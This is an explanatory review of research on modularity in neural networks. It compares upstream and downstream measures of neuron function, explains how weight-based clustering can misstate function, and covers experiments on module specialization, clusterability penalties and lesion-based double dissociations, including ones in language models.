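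Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already there in the untrained networks, while agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. This is probably because the two downstream measures use the same derivatives of the outputs, which a random network has too. The upstream measures have less in common before training. Neighbouring pixels in images of digits tend to be bright together, so two neurons with random weights on different pixels can have correlated activations even though no single pixel affects both. Agreement among downstream measures is therefore weak evidence that training has produced modules.

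Training also narrowed the gap between upstream and downstream partitions, but only slightly. Regularization had a clearer effect. With weak regularization of any of the three types, even the upstream measures barely agreed with one another, but they came to agree strongly as regularization increased. The division into two consistent families thus partly reflects averaging over settings. In lightly regularized networks, the choice of upstream measure also matters a lot.

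With strong L1 penalties, the upstream and downstream partitions agreed moderately, but only when the downstream measures weren't normalized. This may be because a strong L1 penalty leaves some neurons with sizeable weights and others with almost none, so measures that depend on size would separate the neurons in use from the rest. The agreement would then reflect which neurons the network uses and reveal little about what they do.

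Before running the experiments, the team wrote down four predictions, all of which turned out to be wrong to some degree.

| Prediction | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout lowers Q | It should spread each function over many neurons | It raised Q more than either weight penalty |
| Weight decay barely affects Q | Its penalty doesn't depend on how the weights line up with individual neurons | It raised Q |
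| An L1 penalty raises Q | It should remove connections between subnetworks | The effect was surprisingly weak |
| All the measures behave alike | They all describe functional similarity | Upstream and downstream partitions disagreed |

The L1 penalty may have had a weak effect because both penalties left a similar share of weights close to zero. In the wider networks, the L1 penalty began to raise Q for downstream measures, as predicted, but slightly stronger penalties reduced accuracy.

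### Limits of the study

These networks are tiny by current standards, and MNIST has no known sub-tasks. Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether digit recognition has a meaningful modular solution. The disagreement might mean that neurons' upstream and downstream functions really differ, or that the networks have no modules and each measure divides a fairly uniform layer in its own arbitrary way. The transfer test is evidence against mere noise, but it can't show that either partition corresponds to sub-tasks. Lange and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of similarity may agree better in larger models and on more structured tasks. The two-digit task would be a good place to test this because its sub-tasks are known.

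The chance level in Q is another weakness. Network scientists developed it for graphs in which links form at random, but similarities constrain one another. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with neuron B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. A layer can therefore have a positive Q without any modules. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones partly corrects for this, since the constraint applies to both.

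Computing Q on the weights causes a different problem, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) shows for the Louvain algorithm, another popular method for finding communities. Q's chance level assumes that any two neurons could be connected, but in a dense network only neurons in adjacent layers are. As a result, the algorithm splits visually obvious modules into several pieces. Lange and colleagues avoid this by comparing only neurons within the same layer, where any pair can be similar.

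All eight measures also compare neurons in pairs, but three neurons can be related as a group even if no two of them are. Suppose two neurons switch on and off independently, each on half the time, and a third is on exactly when one, but not both, of them is on. Any two of the three then determine the other, but every pair is uncorrelated, so the covariance measure would not detect the relationship.

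One response to these problems is to report several numbers instead of a single partition. For recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports Q for the connections separately from indices of how neuron groups divide the inputs and outputs. Researchers can then see whether two groups differ in what they receive, what they affect, or both.

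### The same split in language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the eight-way comparison on a large model, but language model researchers have encountered the same distinction in other forms. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Much of this research uses sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction, called a feature, can combine many neurons.

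Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored 2,600 features from the language model Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 from the larger Gemma-2 9B. For each feature, they calculated a list of the 20 tokens its direction would most directly promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model favour a token on the list after a neutral opening such as "In my experience,".

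In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. For example, a feature in layer 8 of one of the models fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent text about hair.

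Few features scored high on both measures, partly because of how the scores are defined. To do so, a feature has to fire on a token and then promote the same token as the next one, which is seldom useful in ordinary text. The split also mostly separates early layers from late ones, whereas Lange and colleagues found disagreement within a single layer. Firmer evidence comes from steering the model's text by amplifying features, which was two to three times more effective after discarding features with low output scores. This suggests that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what it does.

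In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions of features based on the texts that most activate them with descriptions based on the tokens they promote. The researchers tested whether each description could predict which new sentences would activate the feature, and whether a judge could use it to pick out text that the model wrote with that feature amplified. Input-based descriptions generally did better on the first test and output-based descriptions on the second, often by large margins. Combining the two usually worked best. For example, one feature activates mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war, and the two are connected by phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

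These two studies look at features one at a time. When features are grouped, do those that fire together also have similar effects? A feature's direction is what it adds to the layer's activity, so features with similar directions should affect later layers in similar ways. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped about 16,000 features of one layer of Gemma-2 2B by how often they fired within the same stretch of 256 tokens, then grouped them again by direction. The two groupings matched better than shuffled ones by 954 standard deviations. With so many features, even a loose match would be far beyond chance, so the agreement is not due to chance, but it could still be loose. The groups were also very coarse. With two groups, for example, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English.

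At a finer scale, the two groupings can differ. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or the day of the week, which language models often represent along curves. An autoencoder may cover such a curve with several features that each respond to one stretch of it. These features belong to one concept but may seldom be active together, so the researchers grouped features that fired together unusually often or unusually rarely. This recovered the curves they had built into artificial data and found known curves in a real model. They report that grouping features by the similarity of their directions may not be enough to find these curves.

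Even two downstream criteria can produce different groups. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) gives a hand-collected example of features related to a wedding feature in an early Gemma model. Features with similar measured effects included "bride and groom" and "ceremony", while features with similar directions included "parents" and "siblings". The researchers chose and judged this single example themselves, but it is a reason to measure effects directly instead of inferring them from the weights.

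Other evidence suggests that training links a neuron's input and output directions. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, neurons read from and write to the same running vector, so the direction that excites a neuron can be compared with the direction it adds. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found that 83.2% of the neurons in their largest trained models, with 405 million parameters, added a direction that pointed against the one that excited them, up from about half before training. When the researchers shuffled the output directions among the neurons partway through training, each output direction changed to suit its new neuron, while the input directions stayed the same.

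Upstream and downstream similarity would largely agree if every neuron's output direction were exactly opposite to its input direction, because neurons that read similar things would then also write similar things. But Oh and colleagues found strong coupling between the two directions only in a small core of neurons in each layer, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes neurons whose output direction has little to do with the directions they detect. The two groupings may therefore agree for only part of a transformer layer, which a researcher could check by clustering the same neurons both ways.

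### Causes or effects

Lange and colleagues end by asking whether a neural representation is defined by its inputs or by its outputs. Philosophers have long disagreed about the same question in animals. In a standard example, a frog has a neuron that fires when a small dark thing moves past, and the firing makes the frog snap at it. If the neuron represents whatever makes it fire, it represents small dark moving things, including pellets an experimenter throws. If it instead represents whatever its effects are useful for, it represents food, and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

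Both views also appear in machine learning. Disentanglement researchers want separate features of the world to drive separate groups of neurons, which is an upstream goal. Others care whether a network can recombine what it has learned to handle new tasks, which depends on what happens downstream. Lange and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which disentangled representations didn't necessarily help networks generalize.

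Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold that the concept a feature represents depends on both its causes and its effects. This works well for describing a single feature, but it can be a very strict rule for grouping neurons. In the four-neuron network, no two neurons match in both causes and effects, so each would be its own cluster. A looser rule has to give more weight to one or the other. By upstream similarity, the cluster of h1 and h2 differs completely from the cluster of h3 and h4, because they carry different inputs. The two clusters have the same function downstream, because each has one neuron that feeds y1 and one that feeds y2.

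## Why densely connected clusters need not have separate functions

The four-neuron network in the last section has two correct groupings by function. One puts h1 with h2 because both copy x1, and the other puts h1 with h3 because both feed y1. If an algorithm groups the neurons using only the weights, its result can depend on a property of the weights that doesn't affect what the network computes.

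### Rescaling a neuron can move the clusters

Suppose the hidden neurons use ReLU and all eight connections have weight 1. The connections form a ring, from x1 to h1, y1, h3, x2, h4, y2, h2 and back to x1. Cutting the ring at two opposite connections gives two halves with a volume of 8 each. The cut connections have a total weight of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. The four ways to do this tie for the lowest n-cut. Two keep h1 with h2, and two keep h1 with h3.

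Now double the weights into the hidden neurons and halve the weights out of them. The outputs stay the same for every input, but the n-cuts are different:

| Weights in / weights out | {x1, h1, h2, y2} and {x2, h3, h4, y1} | {x1, h1, h3, y1} and {x2, h2, h4, y2} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 / 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 / 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the second row, each half of the first partition has a volume of 10 and the two cut connections weigh 0.5 each, which gives 1/10 + 1/10. (With the factor of one half that Hod and colleagues use, the values are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.40.) If we multiply the incoming weights by any number c and divide the outgoing weights by c, the first partition has an n-cut of 1/(1 + c²) and the second has c²/(1 + c²). With c = 10, the first n-cut is about 0.01, which would look like almost perfect separation, but the network computes exactly the same function as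 it does with c = 1, where the two partitions tie.

Weight decay adds a penalty of c² + 1/c² for each hidden neuron in this network. The penalty is lowest at c = 1, so it pushes incoming and outgoing weights towards equal size. Extreme cases like c = 10 should therefore be rare in networks trained with weight decay. But at c = 1 the two partitions tie, so the weights still give no reason to prefer one functional grouping over the other.

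Accounting for batch normalization removes part of the problem. Batch normalization divides each channel's activations by their standard deviation, then multiplies them by a learned number, γ, and adds a learned constant. Doubling all the weights into a channel also doubles the standard deviation, so the division cancels the change. Filan and colleagues rescale the weights to account for this step, so doubling the incoming weights doesn't change their graph. But doubling γ and the constant while halving the weights out of the channel would change the corrected graph without changing the network's output, just as in the table.

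### Signs, data and longer paths

The weight graph also leaves out the signs of the weights, so it doesn't show when signals along different paths cancel. Suppose neuron p in one cluster feeds two neurons that both pass its signal on to neuron q in another cluster, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. The two signals cancel, so p has no effect on q. The graph still contains two strong paths from p to q, and both lower the measured separation of the clusters.

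The size of a weight also doesn't show how much signal travels along it. A weight of 0.1 from a neuron whose activation ranges from 0 to 100 can change the next neuron's sum by 10, while a weight of 1 from a neuron that ranges from 0 to 1 can change it by only 1. The weight graph still treats the second connection as the stronger one. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are almost always black, so the weights out of them have almost no effect on the network's answers. Without weight decay or pruning, those weights stay close to their random initial values, and they still count towards the n-cut.

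In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation in Neural Networks*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) tried to recover function from the weights by following whole paths through the network. They trained small recurrent networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 16 outputs. In one task, the inputs came in four groups over five time steps and the network had to report each group's average, so each group's inputs should influence only that group's outputs.

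The weights among the hidden neurons had a correlation of 0.24 with this ideal pattern. The researchers also multiplied the signed weights along every path from an input to an output and added up the results, counting longer paths less. These sums had a correlation of 0.99 with the ideal pattern. In three other tasks, where the network had to subtract, add or multiply group averages, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.19 for the hidden weights and between 0.92 and 0.99 for the path sums.

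Summing over paths accounts for signs, because paths with opposite effects cancel. In a ReLU network it also accounts for scale, because the factors c and 1/c multiply to 1 along any path through a hidden neuron. The low correlation for the weights is weaker evidence against clusters than it seems, because hidden neurons, unlike inputs and outputs, have no fixed order. The hidden weights could contain four clean blocks in scrambled order, which a clustering algorithm would find, and still have a low correlation with the ideal pattern. Path sums on their own don't assign hidden neurons to groups, because they describe only how inputs affect outputs.

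### Two modules with a known number of links

These arguments show that clusters could fail to match functions. To find out how often this happens, a researcher can build clusters into a network, train it on a task with known parts and then measure what each cluster does. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, did this with two modules. Each module is a small recurrent network of n neurons, all connected to one another. The researchers choose what fraction p of the n² possible connections from one module to the other to include, and p is the same in both directions.

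In the main experiment, each module sees one handwritten digit, and the network must report one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if they differ. The researchers chose this task because it is easy to divide between the modules. Each module can recognize its own digit alone and needs only one bit of information about the other, whether it is odd or even. This network should therefore be among the most likely to divide its work between its modules.

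The researchers measure how cleanly the network divides with the modularity score Q, here counting connections instead of similarities. For two equal modules it simplifies to

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which is 0 if every possible link exists and approaches 0.5, the highest value for two modules, as the links disappear. For modules of 25 neurons, the size in the main experiment, the formula gives these values:

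| Links in each direction | p | Q | Share of a module's connections that lead out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.0096 | 0.490 | 1% |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 208 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 625 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

They measure function in three ways. In probing, they freeze the trained network and train a new small network to name one of the digits from the state of a single module. In ablation, they train a new readout to name the digits from both modules together, then blank out one module and record how much worse the readout gets. In the correlation test, they compare a module's states for pairs of inputs that share one digit but not the other. A module devoted to the first digit should be in a similar state whenever the first digit is the same.

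Each method gives a score M for every combination of module and digit, which the researchers rescale so that 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Then

specialization of module m = M(m, first digit) − M(m, second digit)

specialization of the network = |specialization of module 1 − specialization of module 2| / 2

Suppose a probe on module 1 identifies the first digit correctly 95% of the time and the second digit 55% of the time, and these accuracies are reversed for module 2. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.50. The modules have specializations of 0.44 and −0.44, and the network's specialization is 0.44. If a probe identified both digits equally well from each module, the network's specialization would be 0.

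Networks with a Q above 0.4 were only weakly specialized until Q came close to its maximum, when all three measures rose steeply. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons, and two of the three measures began to rise only above a Q of 0.49. At that level, about 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction remain, which is far more than a module needs to send one bit.

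Q exaggerates how suddenly specialization changes. In the table, all the networks with 1 to 69 links have a Q between 0.40 and 0.50, so any change among them looks like a jump at the end of the scale. On a logarithmic scale of p, specialization falls more gradually as links are added. Béna and Goodman say that Q may not be the best measure of structure, and they did not test alternatives systematically.

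Even so, these modules were much more isolated than the clusters in ordinary trained networks. At a Q of 0.4, about a tenth of a module's connections lead out of it. In the pruned image classifiers that Filan's team divided into four clusters in 2020, nearly half of a typical cluster's connection strength led out of it. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is based on the number of connections and the second on their total weight, but the modules that failed to specialize were clearly more isolated.

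The three measures capture something narrower than "function", though. The probe measures what a newly trained readout can extract from a module, which may be more than the rest of the network uses. The 2021 version mentions that a retrained readout could identify the digits very well even from a module with random weights, because the module's state still contained so much of the picture. The researchers therefore passed the information through a layer of only five neurons. The ablation test also uses a newly trained readout, so it doesn't measure the damage to the network's own answers. A low specialization score therefore means that both modules contain information about both digits, but not necessarily that each module does both jobs.

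### What made the modules specialize

Béna and Goodman then varied the task, the size of the modules and the layout of the network. They made the two digits match more often than chance, and the modules specialized less as matches became more frequent, because each digit then reveals much about the other. The modules specialized more when each received letters from its own separate set instead of digits, because learning to recognize one set helps little with the other.

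Resources also affected specialization, and their effect depended on the layout. When each module received only its own digit, the number of links was the main influence, since the links were its only source of information about the other digit. When both modules received both digits, specialization was weaker overall and module size mattered most. The modules specialized only when they were too small for one of them to recognize both digits alone.

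Specialization also depended on how the network produced its answer. In one layout, each module had its own output and the more confident module decided. The same module often ended up deciding, which required it to know both digits, and the specialization score was lower. Béna and Goodman point out that this could be called a division of labour, with one module deciding and the other supplying context, and that their measures don't detect it. A shared output layer gave higher specialization, as did a narrow layer of five neurons before the output.

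Specialization also changes while the network runs. With a fixed picture and many links, it dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange information, then stayed level. With noisy pictures, where every time step adds new evidence, it kept falling in densely linked networks. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times. Both modules started to specialize in a digit when it was the only one visible, and each returned to its own digit once both had appeared. The connections stayed the same throughout each run, so no single partition of them could match the modules' functions at every step.

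### A penalty on links between clusters

Béna and Goodman fixed the links by hand. Other researchers add a term to the loss that rewards separation, so that training determines the links. Filan and colleagues tried this on small dense networks in 2021 and made them more clusterable with little drop in accuracy, but they did not test what the clusters did.

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, reported that a similar penalty produced separate and smaller circuits for the classes of CIFAR-10. Golechha withdrew that paper in July 2025. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, developed the method further. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k groups and match each group on one side with a group on the other. The clusterability of the matrix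 is then

C = (sum of squared weights inside matched groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

If the weights are spread evenly, C is 1/k. The training loss is cross-entropy minus λC, where λ sets how strongly training favours separation. The groups are equal-sized blocks of neighbouring neurons, because choosing them with a clustering algorithm first made no lasting difference in the experiments.

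The penalty makes the weights much more clustered. Before fine-tuning, the best four groups that spectral clustering found in Pythia-70M, a small language model, had a C of 0.24, about the 0.25 expected by chance. After two epochs of fine-tuning with the penalty, C was 0.97. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition solved the task completely with every matrix fully divided. Its representations of numbers were similar to those other researchers had found in an ordinary network, which suggests that it had learned the same method of addition.

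The clearest gain from the penalty was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, the team removed connections one by one as long as the network could do without them, then counted the remaining parameters. The circuits left in networks trained without the penalty had on average 61.25% more parameters than those in networks trained with it. The penalty can't account for this difference by zeroing connections between clusters, because there are too few of them. The team counts 1,024 such connections among 271,424 parameters, or 0.4%. Dividing a 64-by-64 layer into four blocks actually leaves 3,072 connections between blocks, but that is still only about 1% of the parameters.

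The group changed its mind about whether the clusters specialized. The February 2025 version reported that they did. When the researchers switched off one cluster at a time in a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell sharply for particular classes. When they left only one cluster on, the network could still recognize some classes, and one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for deer. But the plots show only the network with the penalty. They needed a comparison with arbitrary blocks of neurons in an ordinary network, which may also matter more for some classes than for others.

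The later version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, includes such comparisons for language models and concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". When a one-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on chemistry questions sorted by topic, its clusters didn't specialize by topic and the model did worse. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the main text and the appendix give opposite readings of the results. The main text, based on a plot, says that only one or two of the four clusters could solve most examples alone in the modular model, compared with three or four in the ordinary one. The appendix says that three clusters were sufficient for many examples in the modular model. The first reading implies that the penalty made the clusters more specialized, and the second that it made them more redundant.

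Béna and Goodman's experiments suggest a reason for the disappointing result. The penalty limits what passes between clusters within a matrix, but not what reaches a cluster from outside. In the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers illustrate the clustering with a layer near the end, and the ordinary dense layer before it can give every cluster information about every part of the picture. Béna and Goodman tested a similar layout, in which both modules saw both digits, and the modules specialized only when they were too small to do everything. In a language model, information has even more ways to pass between clusters, since the penalty applies only to some of the matrices.

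The group proposes another explanation, that its measure may work at the wrong level of detail. It also argues that modular layers are easier to study even when the modules don't specialize, because a layer split into blocks can represent far fewer features, which leaves less to search through. This argument depends on each feature lying within one block, but a later dense layer can read combinations of neurons from several blocks.

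### Modules that compete for inputs

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) compares this penalty with a method that also divides a layer into modules but ignores the weights. For each picture, the method measures the strength of each module's response as the square root of the sum of its squared activations, then switches off all the modules except the strongest. An extra term in the loss, which uses no class labels, makes the choice confident for each picture and spreads the choices evenly over the modules across many pictures. In most experiments the modules can also change size during training, but their total size is fixed.

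The team tested this in a small convolutional network with three hidden dense layers of 512 neurons, trained on 100 classes of ImageNet. They measured specialization with the mutual information between a picture's class and the module that responds most strongly:

MI = sum over classes c and modules k of p(c, k) log [p(c, k) / (p(c) p(k))]

where p(c, k) is the share of pictures that belong to class c and excite module k most. MI is zero if the class says nothing about the module. With four modules, the highest possible value is log 4, or about 1.39, which requires each class to have one fixed module and all modules to be used equally. The table shows the results with four modules in the second dense layer.

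| Network | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 MI | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 47.8% | 0.114 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.049 | 49.0% | 0.139 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.649 | 48.9% | 0.493 |

The clusterability penalty barely changed MI, while competition raised it to almost half of the maximum on ImageNet-100. Neither method reduced accuracy much. Rossigneux and Haroun write in their introduction that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy, but in their results accuracy fell by only about one point on ImageNet-100 and not at all on CIFAR-100. The competing modules also grouped similar classes. Two classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, had the same main module about three times as often as expected by chance. When the researchers trained separate networks with four and eight competing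 modules, 28% of the pairs of classes that shared a module in the four-module network also shared one in the eight-module network, twice the chance level of 14%. With the clusterability penalty, the share was 22%, slightly below its chance level of 24%.

However, MI favors the competing modules. Training pushes them to respond to different pictures as clearly as possible, and MI is based on which module responds most. In the other networks, all the modules stay active, so the strongest one has no special role, and a module could specialize without ever responding most strongly.

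The researchers also ran a lesion test, which treats the methods more equally. They assigned each class to the module that responds most strongly to it, removed one module at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy on that module's classes with the drop on all other classes. The last column shows how evenly the classes are divided, from 1 if one module is assigned all of them to 4 if each is assigned a quarter.

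| Network | Layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap | Effective number of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 3.32 |
| Clusterability penalty | second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 2.48 |
| Clusterability penalty | third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 1.71 |
| Competing modules | second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 3.99 |
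| Competing modules | third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 3.99 |

The modules of the ordinary network are arbitrary blocks of neurons, so they serve as random controls. They have a gap of 10.6 points in the second layer. Some gap is expected, because each class is assigned to the module that responds to it most, and removing that module tends to hurt performance on that class. In that layer, the competing modules' gap was less than half a point larger than that of the arbitrary blocks, although their MI was many times higher. Their advantage was much larger in the third layer.

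The network trained with the clusterability penalty does better on this test than its MI would suggest, with a gap about twice that of the ordinary network in both layers. So imposing clusters did make damage more selective. But the classes were divided unevenly. In the third layer, 86 of the 100 classes belonged to one module, and the other three modules had 4, 8 and 2. The table also comes from a single training run of each network, and the gaps for modules with so few classes depend on few pictures.

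Rossigneux and Haroun also tested whether the modules could work alone. They trained one version with the same competitive loss but left all the modules on during training. Its modules still became associated with classes, so someone who looked only at which classes activate which module would have called the network modular. But it did poorly when run with one module at a time, because the modules had learned to depend on one another.

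### When connections and functions line up

Connection structure can still follow function. When Watanabe and colleagues trained a network on data from three separate networks, its connections split into groups matching those three networks. Clusters can also appear when no one specifies the modules in advance. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark gave each neuron a position in space and added a penalty to the loss for each connection, proportional to its length. On simple tasks, such as computing a formula built from smaller formulas, the trained networks had modules visible in a drawing of the connections. This evidence is partly visual, but the smaller formulas are known, so a viewer can check whether the modules match them.

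This brain-inspired modular training is based on the idea that long connections use a lot of a brain's resources, so neurons that work together should end up near one another. Béna and Goodman note that researchers who got modules this way had to add another regularization or optimization technique, so penalizing connections may not be enough on its own.

The experiments suggest that dense clusters are likely to have separate functions under three conditions. The task must contain sub-tasks that vary independently in the data. If two digits usually match, for example, training does not push the modules to divide the work. Communication between clusters must be limited, either because there are very few links between them or because training penalizes those links. And each cluster must be unable to do the whole task alone, because it sees only part of the input or has too few neurons.

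A network trained on a task with separable parts need not develop a separate group of neurons for each part. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* describes recurrent networks trained to keep two independent items in memory. The networks developed neurons that responded to a mixture of both items, and they separated the items only when the loss also penalized the information shared by two groups of neurons.

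Ordinary image classifiers only partly meet these conditions. Their layers are usually wide, each channel can receive input from every channel in the layer before, and weight decay is the only penalty on connections. Many classes also share features such as fur or wheels, so there is little reason to keep their computations separate. It is therefore unsurprising that Hod and colleagues found some clusters that mattered much more than random groups and many that didn't. The first layer of their two-digit network, where the clusters mostly separated left from right, comes closer to meeting the conditions because the two digits are independent.

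The order in which structure and function appear may also matter. In the memory experiments, the networks' functions separated before their connections did. If that holds more widely, researchers might do better to look for separate functions first and then identify the weights that implement them, as some methods for finding modules in language models do.

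## Selective damage: the stricter test of separate functions

Researchers can compare one cluster with another by lesioning each one and also recording what the damaged network can still do. The importance test and the coherence tests don't make this comparison.

Neuropsychologists have long used lesions to test whether functions are separate. Some people with brain injuries can no longer recognize faces but still recognize objects, and others have the opposite problem. In a double dissociation like this one, damage to part A harms function A but spares function B, and damage to part B does the reverse.

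*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports an example from small recurrent networks. In each trial, the network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal indicating which one to report. There are two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time. The researchers identified a part of the network's activity that serves the motion decision, a part that serves the colour decision, and a remainder. The parts are combinations of neurons rather than separate groups, but the logic of the test is the same. The table shows accuracy after removing each part.

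| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion part | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Averaged over the two tasks, removing the motion part lowers accuracy by 20 points, removing the colour part lowers it by 17, and removing the remainder lowers it by 15. The three parts would therefore score about equally on an importance test, but the table shows that the remainder serves both tasks, while each of the other parts serves mainly one.

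Saha and colleagues summarize such a table with a double dissociation index:

index = smaller intended drop − larger collateral drop (or 0 if this is negative)

An intended drop is the fall in performance on a task when its own part is removed, and a collateral drop is the fall when the other task's part is removed. Here the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Both parts have to pass, so if removing the colour part did nothing, the index would be zero, however selective the motion part was.

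The test requires selective damage in both directions because one task may be more fragile than the other. If any damage hurt the motion task first, removing almost any part of the network could harm motion and spare colour. But that fragility can't explain a second lesion that harms colour and spares motion.

Even a double dissociation can mislead about what a part does. If removing one transistor from Jonas and Kording's simulated processor stops only the first game, and removing another stops only the second, the result is a double dissociation, but neither transistor's function is specific to a game. Researchers can guard against this by testing how damage to each part affects many tasks that share a function but differ in other ways.

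### Starting from a function

A double dissociation requires functions that the researcher can name and measure. Most studies that test for one therefore reverse Hod and colleagues' order. They choose a function, find the parts of the network that serve it, and then damage those parts.

An early example is *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021) by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber. They froze a trained network and, for each sub-task, learned a mask that removes some of the weights but leaves the network able to do that sub-task. They concluded that common networks fail to reuse parts and often use different weights for the same operation in different contexts.

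A double dissociation can occur between two parts of a network that do the same kind of computation. Suppose a network adds two separate pairs of numbers with two separate sets of weights. Damaging one set harms only the first sum, and damaging the other harms only the second. This is a clean double dissociation, but both sets do addition. Whether their functions differ depends on whether "adding the first pair" counts as a different function from "adding the second".

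Starting from a function also risks circularity. If a researcher picks the neurons that matter most on certain examples, lesioning them will hurt performance on those examples, even if the choice partly reflects chance. The test must therefore use data that played no part in the choice.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, dealt with the problem by using one task to choose neurons and another to test them. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters.

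Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers estimated each neuron's contribution as

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × effect of the activation on the answer

where the effect is how much a small change in the activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and also influences the answer, so the score combines the upstream and downstream views of a neuron's function. For each task, the researchers added up the scores over all the pairs and took the top 0.1% of neurons, which is about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons, depending on the model.

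They then lesioned the top neurons for one task while the model did another, by giving those neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. The 46 tasks gave 2,070 ordered pairs, excluding those that would test a task's neurons on the task used to select them.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they came from different domains. A supplementary table that lists the models separately gives averages of 23.5 and 2.7. The table shows the drops by domain.

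| Domain | Own neurons lesioned, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons lesioned, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons lesioned, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Comparing domains is a better control than using random neurons, because nearly any group picked for its influence would have a larger effect than a random one. Here the control groups are the same size and were picked in the same way, but for a different task.

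The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where neither of the two differences in the table is statistically significant. Both differences are significant in the other three domains.

Some of the "different" tasks are also very similar. Eight of the formal tasks form four pairs that pose the same kind of calculation in digits and in words. Neurons chosen for "132 − 129 =" probably also matter for the spelled-out version, so the 32.0-point drop partly reflects near-identical tasks. A drop in accuracy on code after lesioning neurons chosen for arithmetic would be better evidence about formal reasoning as a whole.

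The replacement activations affect the size of the drops, because they push the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero. The drops within domains were then only 1.5 to 8.5 points, and the drops across domains were 0.3 to 1.3 points.

These smaller numbers matter for the claim that other tasks are spared. The main lesion leaves a neuron unchanged if its activation is the same on both versions of a problem, so it would do no damage there even if the task depended on that neuron. Setting the neuron to zero would reveal the dependence, and the collateral damage stayed low with that lesion too.

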